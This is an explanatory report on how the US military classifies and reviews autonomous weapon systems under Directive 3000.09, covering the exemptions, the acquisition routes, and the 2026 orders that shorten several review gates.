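# How the US military reviews autonomous targeting systems before fielding, and where the reviews can be shortened

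## What an autonomous targeting system is and which reviews it meets

An autonomous targeting system is a weapon, or software joined to a weapon, that can find and select targets by itself. Before the US military fields such a system (makes it available for operational use), officials must separately decide what kind of weapon it is, whether to pay for its development, whether it works, whether it is safe to handle and secure against intruders, whether it is lawful, and who may use it where. A review gate is a point at which a named authority must approve the system, or record a finding about it, before it goes further. The gates are slow, and in 2026 Pentagon leaders ordered officials to speed up several of them. How much is lost by shortening a gate depends on what it was meant to establish and which later gates rely on its findings.

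### Three kinds of weapon, and software that only advises

The Department of Defense policy *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials and reporters call Directive 3000.09, sets the definitions that govern US practice. An executive order of September 2025 gave the department the secondary title Department of War, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. Older documents use the old name, and most orders from 2026 use the new one.

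An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the Israeli Harpy drone as an arguable example because, from the early 1990s, it could detect, attack and destroy enemy radars on its own.

An operator-supervised system is also an autonomous weapon, but it is designed to let an operator stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A familiar example is the Phalanx gun on US Navy ships, which in automatic mode tracks and fires on incoming missiles while a sailor watches.

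A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may also track objects, help identify them, time the shot, and steer the last seconds of flight. Examples include "fire and forget" homing missiles and early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small drone that flies into its target and could keep pursuing a target its operator had chosen even after the data link failed.

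Journalists and academics often use other terms: a human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of an operator-supervised one and "out of the loop" of any other autonomous weapon. The two sets of terms match only roughly, partly because the same hardware can fall into different categories. The arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator still makes the final decision on each attack, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in use.

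Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so software that only advises a human, such as a program that proposes targets to a headquarters, normally falls outside it, however important its proposals are. US forces used a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic to identify almost a thousand targets in the first day of the war with Iran, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*. The directive does apply once the software forms part of a weapon, and it lists cueing possible targets to an operator as a function of semi-autonomous weapons. Just Security points out that it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an attack would fall.

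### Human judgment as the test

US policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, though even officers who work on these weapons have thought it requires one. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required the military to keep a human in the decision to fire. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites his remark as an example of the misunderstanding and calls it simply wrong.

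The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This judgment is broader than manual control, and the Congressional Research Service describes it as covering how, when, where and why people employ the weapon. A commander who sends a drone to destroy radars inside a marked area for two hours has made such decisions, even if nobody approves the individual strikes. The weapon must keep to the time and area its users intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further instructions.

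The appropriate level of human judgment is not fixed. A 2018 US government paper defended this as deliberate, because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. This is reasonable, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while a drone hunting vehicles may have an hour. But it also makes the reviews much harder. Reviewers could fairly easily check a rule that a person must approve every shot, but instead they have to establish from evidence, for each system, whether its combination of software, screen, training and tactics leaves room for appropriate judgment.

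In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carried by NDTV). The official was describing practice, which the written policy does not guarantee. The same report disclosed that the military's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them.

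### The directive from 2012 to 2023

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* in November 2012, and the department amended it in May 2017. In FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then responsible for the subject, said it was in many ways the world's first policy statement on autonomous weapons. He also confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review the policy required.

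Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved the reissue of DoD Directive 3000.09 dated 25 January 2023. In *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the department attributed the update to changes over the past decade and a routine requirement to renew directives. The new version added the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI and set up a working group to support the reviewers. In *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated guide, Scharre (2023), who had led the drafting of the original directive, called it the first major update since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered it inadequate, judging that it revised the earlier policy without radically changing it.

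Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the process has run since. Breaking Defense reported that, according to campaigners who asked in January 2023 about its past use, the Pentagon said it could not comment on specific weapons. This report describes the 2023 text. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, but none had appeared by the end of September 2026.

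### Who decides

The best-known review is the senior review, which Directive 3000.09 requires for certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Three top officials must approve each time. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, who oversees the department's policy on autonomy, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces, take part in both reviews. The third official before development is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also oversees standards for engineering tests. Before fielding, it is the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees buying and maintaining weapons.

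Other offices provide much of the information these officials need. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for tests by ordinary military users under realistic conditions, approves the test plans of major programmes, and evaluates the results for systems the office oversees. The General Counsel, the department's chief lawyer, coordinates on legal reviews. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on how to test AI.

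The military services do most of the work. They design and test the weapon, train its operators, arrange the legal review and submit the system for senior approval. The combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as special operations, then use the weapon and must stay within its exemption or approval.

The offices involved are changing. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a memorandum of 30 September 2026 that gives a new portfolio office for unmanned systems a central role in coordinating investment and prototyping a faster procurement process. The memorandum also starts work towards a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command. Under the 2023 directive, neither the office nor the command has a vote in the senior review.

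### The gates in order

The sequence below applies to an autonomous weapon that needs senior review and goes through full development. In the row on developmental testing, "verification and validation" means checking that a system matches its specification and that the specification suits its real use. An authority to operate is the formal acceptance of a system's cybersecurity risk.

| Gate | Question | Who decides | What it needs from earlier gates |
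|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Is the weapon autonomous, and does its intended use exempt it from senior review? | The service or agency responsible; the working group advises on request | Nothing, beyond a clear account of design and intended use |
| Preliminary legal review | Could a weapon of this design and purpose be lawful? | Service or agency lawyers, with the General Counsel | The account of intended use |
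| Senior review before development | Does the design allow for human judgment, and are the test plans adequate? | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman | Classification; preliminary legal review |
| Acquisition decision | Should the programme enter formal development? | The acquisition official in charge of the programme | Senior approval |
| Developmental testing, with verification and validation | Does the system meet its specification, and how does it fail? | The service; Research and Engineering oversees | The requirements and test plans |
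| Operational testing | Does it work for ordinary users against an enemy who adapts? | The service; the operational test director evaluates systems under oversight | Developmental test results |
| Weapon safety | Is the risk of accidents acceptable? | Service safety authorities | Hazard analysis; test results |
| Authority to operate | Is the cybersecurity risk acceptable? | The official who accepts that risk | Cybersecurity tests |
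| Final legal review | Is the weapon, as built and as intended for use, lawful? | Service or agency lawyers, with the General Counsel | The preliminary review; evidence of how the weapon behaves |
| Senior review before fielding | Have tests and training shown that people can use it with appropriate judgment? | Under Secretaries for Policy and for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman | Testing, safety, cybersecurity and legal findings |
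| Permission to use | May this force use it in this operation, and under what rules? | The combatant commander, within orders from above | The limits of every earlier approval; trained operators |

Testing, safety work, cybersecurity work and the final legal review largely run in parallel, between the acquisition decision and the senior review before fielding, but they depend on one another. Cybersecurity testing is part of verification and validation, and safety boards and lawyers rely on the testers to learn what the weapon does when its sensors give it false information. Classification happens twice, because the department's acquisition rules are supposed to require a written record of any exemption before development and again before fielding.

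No single law or directive lists all these reviews. Directive 3000.09 describes its own approvals as supplementary to other requirements, and for most of the rest it refers to separate documents: Instruction 5000.85 on major acquisitions, Instruction 5000.89 on testing, Military Standard 882E on safety, Instruction 8500.01 on cybersecurity, and Directives 5000.01 and 2311.01 on legal review. An office can therefore shorten the review it controls without anyone having considered all the reviews together. The senior review before fielding, for weapons that need it, is the only one in which three officials must check the testing, safety, cybersecurity and legal work together. Exempt weapons skip the senior review but must still pass the others.

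Under the directive, a weapon is fielded whenever the military places it into operational use, however it was purchased. The military therefore cannot avoid the approval a finished product needs by giving troops a prototype for real missions. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding.

The stated aim of all this is to reduce unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The directive calls for an acceptable level of that risk, consistent with the mission, rather than the lowest possible level.

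### Four ways to shorten a gate

Compression is any change that makes a gate shorter or weaker. It takes four forms. Three appear in an order that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, which covers counter-drone equipment whether or not it is autonomous.

- Less time or evidence. Lawyers should generally finish their review of a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to the official release reprinted as The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.
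- Overlap, where one stage starts before another has ended. If tests point to low or manageable risk, troops can use a system on an interim approval while officials complete the longer-term documentation, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* explains.
- Reuse of an earlier approval. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
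- Bypass. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review under Directive 3000.09. A waiver is a decision by an authorised official that a required review need not take place.

None of these is reckless in itself. A base without working defences against drones remains in danger while it waits for approval. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrected order, dated 5 November, requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Some of the time a review takes is also spent waiting in a queue, and cutting that wait loses no evidence. The ten-day limit may cut only this waiting, since it starts only when the lawyers have what they need, though ten days is short for a weapon unlike any they have seen.

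The other forms carry different risks. Reuse is sound only if nothing relevant has changed since the earlier approval, which is easier to show for a gun than for software that its makers keep updating. With overlap, soldiers receive a weapon before all the work on it is finished, so a problem may be discovered only after the weapon has been used. With a bypass, there may be no finding, and reviewers at any later gate that needed one must proceed without it or produce their own.

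## Deciding whether a system counts as autonomous

Classification is the first step and the easiest to shorten. A waiver or an exemption lets a weapon skip the senior review, in which three top officials must approve it. For a waiver, one of the reviewing officials must persuade the deputy secretary of defense that the military need is urgent, and the department must notify Congress under a law that the Congressional Research Service describes. A service that classifies the weapon as exempt only has to file that finding.

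Exempting semi-autonomous weapons from senior review is usually appropriate. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) compares them to today's precision-guided weapons, and top officials could hardly approve every new precision-guided weapon twice. The exemption is more difficult to apply to weapons near the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous.

### The four exempt uses

The full text of the directive, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), lists four exempt uses in paragraph 1.2.d:

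- Semi-autonomous weapons, whatever kind of force they apply, if they have no mode in which they are intended to function as autonomous weapons.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or ships, aircraft and vehicles with people aboard. They may select only "materiel" (equipment rather than people), and only for local defence against time-critical attacks or attacks in overwhelming numbers.
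- Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against materiel.
- Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, under a separate directive on non-lethal weapons. A jammer that chose which drones' radio links to disrupt would be an example.

A weapon must meet every condition of its exemption to skip senior review. A gun that shoots down missiles is exempt on a crewed destroyer if a sailor can stop it, but it would need review if nobody could stop it or if the Navy meant it to select people as targets. The limit to materiel protects people less than it may seem to, since Scharre counts aircraft and vehicles as materiel, and these often have people inside.

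In 2023 the department widened the defensive exemptions in two ways. Scharre explains that the 2012 text required a supervised weapon to be in the same place as the people it protected, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. A base may now rely on a networked weapon some distance away. A new exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles would also let the Navy put its Aegis air-defence system on an uncrewed ship without special approval. Scharre points out that this exemption is not limited to local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. A service might therefore argue that a supervised weapon escorting a group of drones "defends" them when it destroys a radar many kilometres ahead. Officials might reject that argument, but the wording does not rule it out.

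The department also tightened the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons by adding the condition about modes. Many weapons, including the Army's Patriot air-defence system, can run at several levels of autonomy. A service can no longer call such a weapon semi-autonomous just because its crews usually run it that way. The autonomous mode needs senior review unless it is for one of the exempt defensive uses.

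### What lies outside the directive

Exempt weapons must still follow the directive's rules on design, testing and human judgment. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, unarmed platforms, or autonomous systems that are not weapons. It binds only the Department of Defense, and Human Rights Watch notes that it does not cover the CIA, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones.

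A surveillance drone therefore falls outside the directive until somebody arms it. Human Rights Watch cites past criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because they entered service unarmed. The 2023 directive partly addresses this by requiring senior approval to turn an existing weapon into an autonomous one, unless the new use is exempt.

### One drone under three orders

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on what an operator has selected. An operator may select a single target or a "specific target group", which the 2023 directive defines for the first time as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flight of aircraft. A general class of targets does not qualify, nor does a type, such as one model of tank. Scharre thinks the definition is the most significant clarification in the new text, because the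 phrase had caused considerable confusion. Without it, a service could have claimed that an operator who sent a drone after every tank of one model had "selected" those tanks.

Consider a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and then dives into a target. Suppose that it carries a camera, software that recognises one model of tank, and guidance that can follow a moving vehicle. Its operator could give it any of these orders:

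| Operator's order | What the drone decides | Classification | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack this tank, which the operator sees on a screen | How to follow it and when to dive | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack the column of six tanks that a scout has just found | Which of the six to hit | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack any tank of this model inside this box in the next hour | Whether there is a target, and which one | Autonomous | Yes |

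A drone built to accept all three orders needs the review, however its crews normally use it. Having an operator watch the hunt in the box, ready to call it off, would not exempt it. The drone would then be operator-supervised, but supervised weapons that use lethal force are exempt only when used for defence.

The drone uses the same camera, recognition software and guidance for all three orders. Only the check before the dive differs. Depending on the order, the drone checks whether an object is the tank that the operator marked, belongs to the column, or is the right model in the right place. A programmer could offer the three checks as menu options.

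The order to attack the column is the hardest to classify, because a camera cannot easily tell one tank from another of the same model. The drone may have to search for that model within a few hundred metres of where the scout saw the column. The order is still semi-autonomous because a person knows about those particular tanks and has good reason to think that nothing else nearby fits the description. The directive treats homing missiles in much the same way. They count as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that maximise the chance that only selected targets are in view when the missile's seeker switches on.

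Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025 came close to this kind of order. According to Just Security, operators selected groups of targets on Russian airfields, and the drones could identify and prioritise targets within those groups even after losing the radio link. The method suits parked aircraft because they don't move.

Tanks may move before a weapon reaches them. Just Security describes a swarm launched at a tank formation that scouts detected 20 minutes earlier and that has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in that time, so the targets could be anywhere in a circle of about 300 square kilometres, along with any other tanks of the same model. Just Security says it is unclear whether the swarm may then search for individual tanks, and who would be responsible for an unlawful attack. The directive suggests a cautious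 answer, because a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operator intended must break off or get further instructions. A drone that instead searches for the scattered tanks is selecting targets by type, and its makers should expect a senior review.

### Weapons that doctrine keeps semi-autonomous

Some weapons, like the Altius drone, can do more by themselves than their users allow. In some cases, according to Just Security, only doctrine and policy keep the weapon from operating fully autonomously.

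The directive does not clearly classify a weapon that has an autonomous mode its crews are told not to use. It defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, but a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is *intended* to do. A drone that carries hunting software, and whose crews have orders never to use it, fits both definitions. The exemption does not resolve this, because it depends on whether the weapon has a mode in which it is "intended" to act autonomously. Scharre reads this strictly and concludes that a weapon with an autonomous mode must go through the review. A service could reply that it does not intend crews to use a mode that its doctrine forbids.

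The service's reading has some merit. Doctrine does constrain a disciplined force, and if capability alone triggered the review, officials might have to examine a great many guided weapons with modern recognition software. But doctrine is much easier to change than hardware. A commander who keeps losing drones to jamming will be tempted to use the mode that needs no radio link. If the service classified the drone as semi-autonomous, testers may never have tried that mode and crews may never have trained for it. The commander would need new approval to use it, but nothing in the drone would prevent its use. A manufacturer can largely remove the problem by deleting the hunting software or locking it so that crews cannot turn it on, and testers can then check the basis for the classification.

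Even after an attack, outsiders may be unable to tell how a weapon was operating. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya to attack convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously. The drones' manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out their precision strikes.

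### Software that shapes the choice of target

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the best-known American targeting software. Every combatant command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and in March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense moved to give it stable long-term funding. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a demonstration in which 20 people in an Army corps used Maven to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Each person presumably has to take more of the software's output on trust, yet the directive doesn't cover software that only advises.

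In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways object to this gap. They argue that decision support software already influences decisions to kill and can introduce errors, bias and risks of escalation. They think it has escaped scrutiny because officials wrongly presume that people remain in charge.

Specialists disagree about whether Maven is a weapons system. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports that a four-star US general, Donahue, called it one. Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer who once had authority to launch Tomahawk missiles, agreed. Her reason was that operators of older automated weapons spent weeks in school learning how their systems fail, and she thinks soldiers who make lethal decisions through Maven should train in the same way. Other targeting experts rejected the label but conceded that people had unofficially used Maven for targeting.

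It is also unclear how much the software decides in practice. Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says* reports that Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in November 2026 that target development relied less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite images and other human-led work. His remarks are hard to reconcile with the reported use of Anthropic's chatbot to find targets in Iran. The same article says planners used an AI targeting system in preparing the February strike that hit an Iranian girls' school and killed more than 100 people. US forces had mistaken the school for a military target. The government has not released its findings, so the public does not know whether the software contributed to the mistake.

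### The 2026 debate over definitions

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 opened the definitions to revision by ordering the overdue update to the directive and yearly reviews of it. The department had published no new text by early December.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes the largest change. The current definition describes a function, selecting and engaging targets, whatever the system is made of. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets to drones and decides when to strike would perform that function as fully as a drone does. CSIS would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in the software that commands it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The proposal is not meant to slow the military down. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and that Russia is already learning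 from autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

The new definition might change less than its backers hope. Maven would stay outside it as long as a person approved each target, even hurriedly, because the software would still depend on human intervention. CSIS also writes that the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is a much broader rule. The department would have to choose between the two.

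Others want rules for advisory software whether or not it counts as a weapon. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations as well as by weapons. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes a Hudson Institute analyst who said a proposal in Congress would also require "some kind of governance" for the software used to plan strikes in Iran. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) treats recommending targets and controlling weapons as separate problems.

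There is a good case for keeping the present definitions. They don't mention machine learning, so they fit the decades-old Harpy as well as the latest drones, as CSIS pointed out in 2022 when it argued against a broad rewrite. Maven and similar programs also do much besides targeting, and their developers update them constantly. If these programs counted as autonomous weapons, top officials might have to decide repeatedly whether an update had changed the system enough to need a new approval, and they would have less time for drones that find and attack targets by themselves. Advisory software can also do harm in a different way, when a tired officer approves a bad proposal, and requiring a weapon to break off its attack outside a set area wouldn't prevent that. Just Security would keep the existing categories but have the Pentagon specify how narrowly a target group must be defined and which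 category AI agents belong in.

Separate rules seem better for software that advises, along with the kind of training Probasco wants. Software that picks targets and launches weapons, with no human approval between the two steps, already does what the directive calls autonomous, and the update should say plainly that it is part of the weapon. This may soon matter because in June the Pentagon announced that it was building a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting, though its chief AI officer promised to keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision", as NDTV reported.

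The definitions also affect contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and that Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. A refusal like Anthropic's covers much more if the software that directs drones counts as an autonomous weapon.

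### Recording the decision and catching mistakes

Before 2023, the acquisition process did not require officials to ask whether a weapon needed senior review. They must now record any exemption from that review before development and again before fielding, a duty Scharre compares to ticking a box. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must ensure that acquisition rules include this duty. The second check is useful because a drone that initially relied on an operator to pick each tank may have gained a mode for hunting tanks on its own by the time it is finished.

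However, the duty covers weapons that a service considers exempt, but not software that the service doesn't consider a weapon. The directive therefore doesn't require a record of the decision that software isn't a weapon, the decision that people argued about most in 2026.

A service that is unsure can ask the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, which includes policy, acquisition, engineering, testing, legal and AI officials as well as the Joint Staff. The group only gives advice, and the directive does not empower it to call in a weapon on its own initiative. Human Rights Watch complained in 2023 that it was still unclear who was responsible for deciding whether a weapon needed review. A Pentagon official had told campaigners that staff were "constantly having conversations" about which weapons fell under the directive. Such conversations may help, but they depend on someone bringing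 the weapon up.

The services have reasons not to classify a system as autonomous. In 2022 CSIS suggested that the strongest proof of the senior review's rigour was that no organisation had even tried to pass it. But this could also be because services designed or described their weapons to avoid the review. Which explanation is correct cannot be determined from the public evidence.

Officials can also wrongly believe that policy requires a human in every decision to fire. Colonel Pelini believed this while he was responsible for counter-drone technology, for which the directive expressly exempts some autonomous uses. The misunderstanding has lasted. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official who said that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop". An officer who believes this may hold back a permitted defence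 against drones, or may never think to ask whether a new weapon is autonomous.

Congress is poorly placed to notice a wrong classification. The department must tell the defence committees about waivers, and about changes to the directive within 30 days. It must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A weapon that a service has wrongly labelled semi-autonomous need not appear in any of these reports. Writing the directive's requirements into law, as the Congressional Research Service suggests, would not by itself reveal a wrong label.

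Auditors can look more closely. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The office that helps teach the department's responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. The survey covered those guidelines, not how systems are classified, but it suggests that few people in the department have the time and knowledge to question a system's label.

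The people who run the later gates probably have the best chance of catching a wrong classification. Testers can see whether a drone dives at a tank that nobody selected. Lawyers can compare the stated use with the design, and commanders must keep an exempt weapon within its exempt use. They all need the exemption record and time to check it against the weapon, so an order that shortens testing or legal review also makes errors in classification harder to catch.

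## How the choice of acquisition route changes the order of reviews

After a service has classified a weapon, it can buy or build it by several routes, which differ in how much officials must settle before engineers start work and in which events count as formal decisions. Directive 3000.09 ties the senior review to two events, the start of formal development and fielding. The choice of route can therefore change when senior officials first examine an autonomous weapon.

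### From a military need to a funded programme

A programme needs a requirement, money and permission to begin, and each comes from a different process. The requirement comes first. Inside Government Contracts' *JCIDS Rewired* (2025) explains that the requirement defines the problem and so determines what everyone else will buy or build. For an anti-tank drone, it might set how far the drone must fly, how long it must wait over an area and how reliably it must tell a tank from a lorry. Until 2025 the services wrote long justifications for new programmes and sent them through layers of approval at the Joint Staff, under the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS).

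The service then puts the programme in its budget request, and Congress must approve the money. Because officials plan budgets well ahead, a drone that does well in a trial may wait a year or more for funds to buy it in quantity. Pentagon officials call this gap the "valley of death". Finally, an official called the milestone decision authority allows the programme to start and to pass from one stage to the next.

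The table shows the main routes as the department's instructions described them before the overhaul of November 2025. A prototype agreement is a kind of contract, so a service can use one within another route or before it has chosen a route.

| Route | Intended time to fielding | Decision points | Main documents | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major programme | No fixed limit; often a decade or more | Milestone A (mature the technology), Milestone B (develop the weapon), Milestone C (start production) | Approved requirement, acquisition strategy, independent cost estimate, test master plan | The service's acquisition chief or the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment |
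| Middle tier | A usable prototype, or completed fielding, within five years | Entry to rapid prototyping or rapid fielding; a decision on what follows | Shorter requirement, acquisition strategy, cost estimate, test strategy | The service's acquisition chief or a delegate; the Under Secretary for the largest programmes |
| Urgent need | Under two years | Acceptance of the need as urgent; development; production; later, whether to keep the system | Statement of the urgent need, brief acquisition and test plans | An official the service designates |
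| Software | A first usable version within a year of first funding, then at least yearly updates | Entry to planning; entry to execution; each release | Statement of needs, agreement with users, test and cybersecurity strategies | An official the service designates |
| Prototype agreement | Whatever the agreement sets | Award; successful completion; sometimes a production contract without a new competition | The agreement, with its criteria for success | The contracting official; senior officials for large sums |

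Whichever acquisition route a service uses, the directive requires realistic developmental and operational testing, and officials must keep a record of exempt weapons. A fast route gives them less time to carry out these duties.

### When formal development begins

The first senior review must take place before "formal development", which the Department of Defense defines differently for major programmes and all others. In a major programme, formal development begins at Milestone B, when the decision authority commits the programme to engineering the weapon it intends to buy. In any other programme, it begins once the weapon has passed its preliminary design review, a technical meeting at which engineers show that a basic design can meet the requirement. The design review comes at the end of the phase for maturing the technology and reducing risk, when engineers build early models to find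 out whether the technology works.

The second definition suits a programme that resembles a major one but costs less. A middle-tier programme need not have a separate phase for maturing technology. A software team may revise its design with every release, and a company offering a working drone may have finished designing it before the department heard of it. Officials could pick an equivalent moment in each case, but the directive contains no instructions for choosing it.

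The loitering munition described earlier hunts for any tank of one model inside a set area. If it is run as a major programme, it reaches the three reviewing officials as a design with a test plan. They can ask for a better way to call off an attack, or for tests against decoys, before the service commits to development. Under a prototype agreement, a company might instead build 50 of the munitions, which soldiers then fly in exercises for nine months. If nobody has declared that formal development has begun, the service may not ask for senior approval until it wants to send the munitions to a combat unit. The first review then takes place shortly before the second, and officials check the test plan after most of the tests have been done.

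Experiments are meant to come before the review. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that Horowitz said the directive does not cover the science and technology stage, which includes laboratory research and field experiments. Even advanced projects, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship, were still at that stage then. This order is sensible because top officials cannot review every idea in a laboratory, and experiments give them something to review. It becomes a problem when experiments continue until the weapon is almost ready for use.

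A late first review lets officials look at flight data instead of promises. But by then the service has spent the money and trained the crews. A change that would once have meant revising a few drawings may now require rebuilding every munition, so officials will be more reluctant to demand it.

The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the department will develop and then field. This suggests that a weapon bought as a finished commercial product may need only the second review.

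"Fielding" is harder to postpone on paper because its definition covers any operational use, expressly including use in middle-tier programmes and prototyping efforts. The second senior review therefore belongs before the first operational use on every route, though the amount of evidence available by then varies greatly.

### Who approves the requirement

Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ended JCIDS in a memorandum first dated 20 August 2025. The published version, the Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), is dated 7 November. It directs the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a senior body that used to approve the services' requirements, to stop doing so as far as the law permits. Each service now approves its own. The few documents that still need joint approval get a single round of comments and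 a decision within 15 days.

The council instead ranks the military's main operational problems each year. A new board, led by the vice chairman and the deputy secretary, recommends which solutions to fund from a reserve that begins with the 2027 budget. The reserve is meant to help successful experiments reach production. This could save more time than cutting paperwork, because a drone that already works may lack only funding.

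For most weapons, then, the requirement no longer needs joint approval, and the service decides. The memorandum leaves the senior reviews, testing and legal review in place, but it affects what the reviewers and testers work from. Developmental testers check a weapon against its requirement, which the service that wants the weapon now usually sets alone. The memorandum also asks the services to give acquisition staff more freedom to trade performance for faster delivery or lower cost. Giving up some of a drone's range would do little harm, but giving up some of its ability to recognise tanks would make unintended engagements more likely, and a tester who checked only the revised requirement could still pass the drone.

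The vice chairman also no longer sees important requirements early, through the council, though he still has a vote in both senior reviews. The review before development may now be the first time his staff examine a particular autonomous weapon, so holding it on time matters more.

The directive also requires the three officials to verify, before fielding, that safety and cybersecurity measures follow several documents, including the JCIDS Manual. Hegseth and Feinberg ordered the manuals governing JCIDS rescinded within 120 days. Officials can still check the measures against the other documents, but the update to the directive will have to replace the reference to the JCIDS Manual.

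A service official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025) acknowledged that the department could now go much faster, but asked whether it was "moving faster in the right direction". Joint approval was slow, but it let people outside the service ask that question about each weapon.

### Colonels who can buy drones

The reformers' main argument is that drone designs age faster than the old process ran. In the Department of Defense memorandum *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (10 July 2025), Hegseth writes of the "technological half-life" of drones and says that drones caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine. He gives no figure for the half-life, but suppose that a drone loses half its advantage over enemy jammers every six months. If the service freezes the design two years before fielding, the drone arrives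 with a sixteenth of its original advantage. If the service freezes it five years before fielding, the drone arrives with about a thousandth.

Hegseth's answer is to buy small lots every few months and let troops modify what they get. The memorandum covers drones of up to about 25 kilograms, and it moves several decisions a long way down:

- Colonels and Navy captains in command may buy these drones, test them and train with them, including laboratory prototypes and drones that troops make themselves.
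- The same officers may grant an authority to operate, provided that the drones stay on closed networks cut off from the department's own.
- After testing, the first general or admiral in the chain of command may approve large purchases and add American-made drones to the "Blue List", from which every unit can buy.
- The services must exempt small drones from airworthiness and release requirements, with few exceptions.
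- The boards that approve fitting weapons to small drones must respond within 30 days.

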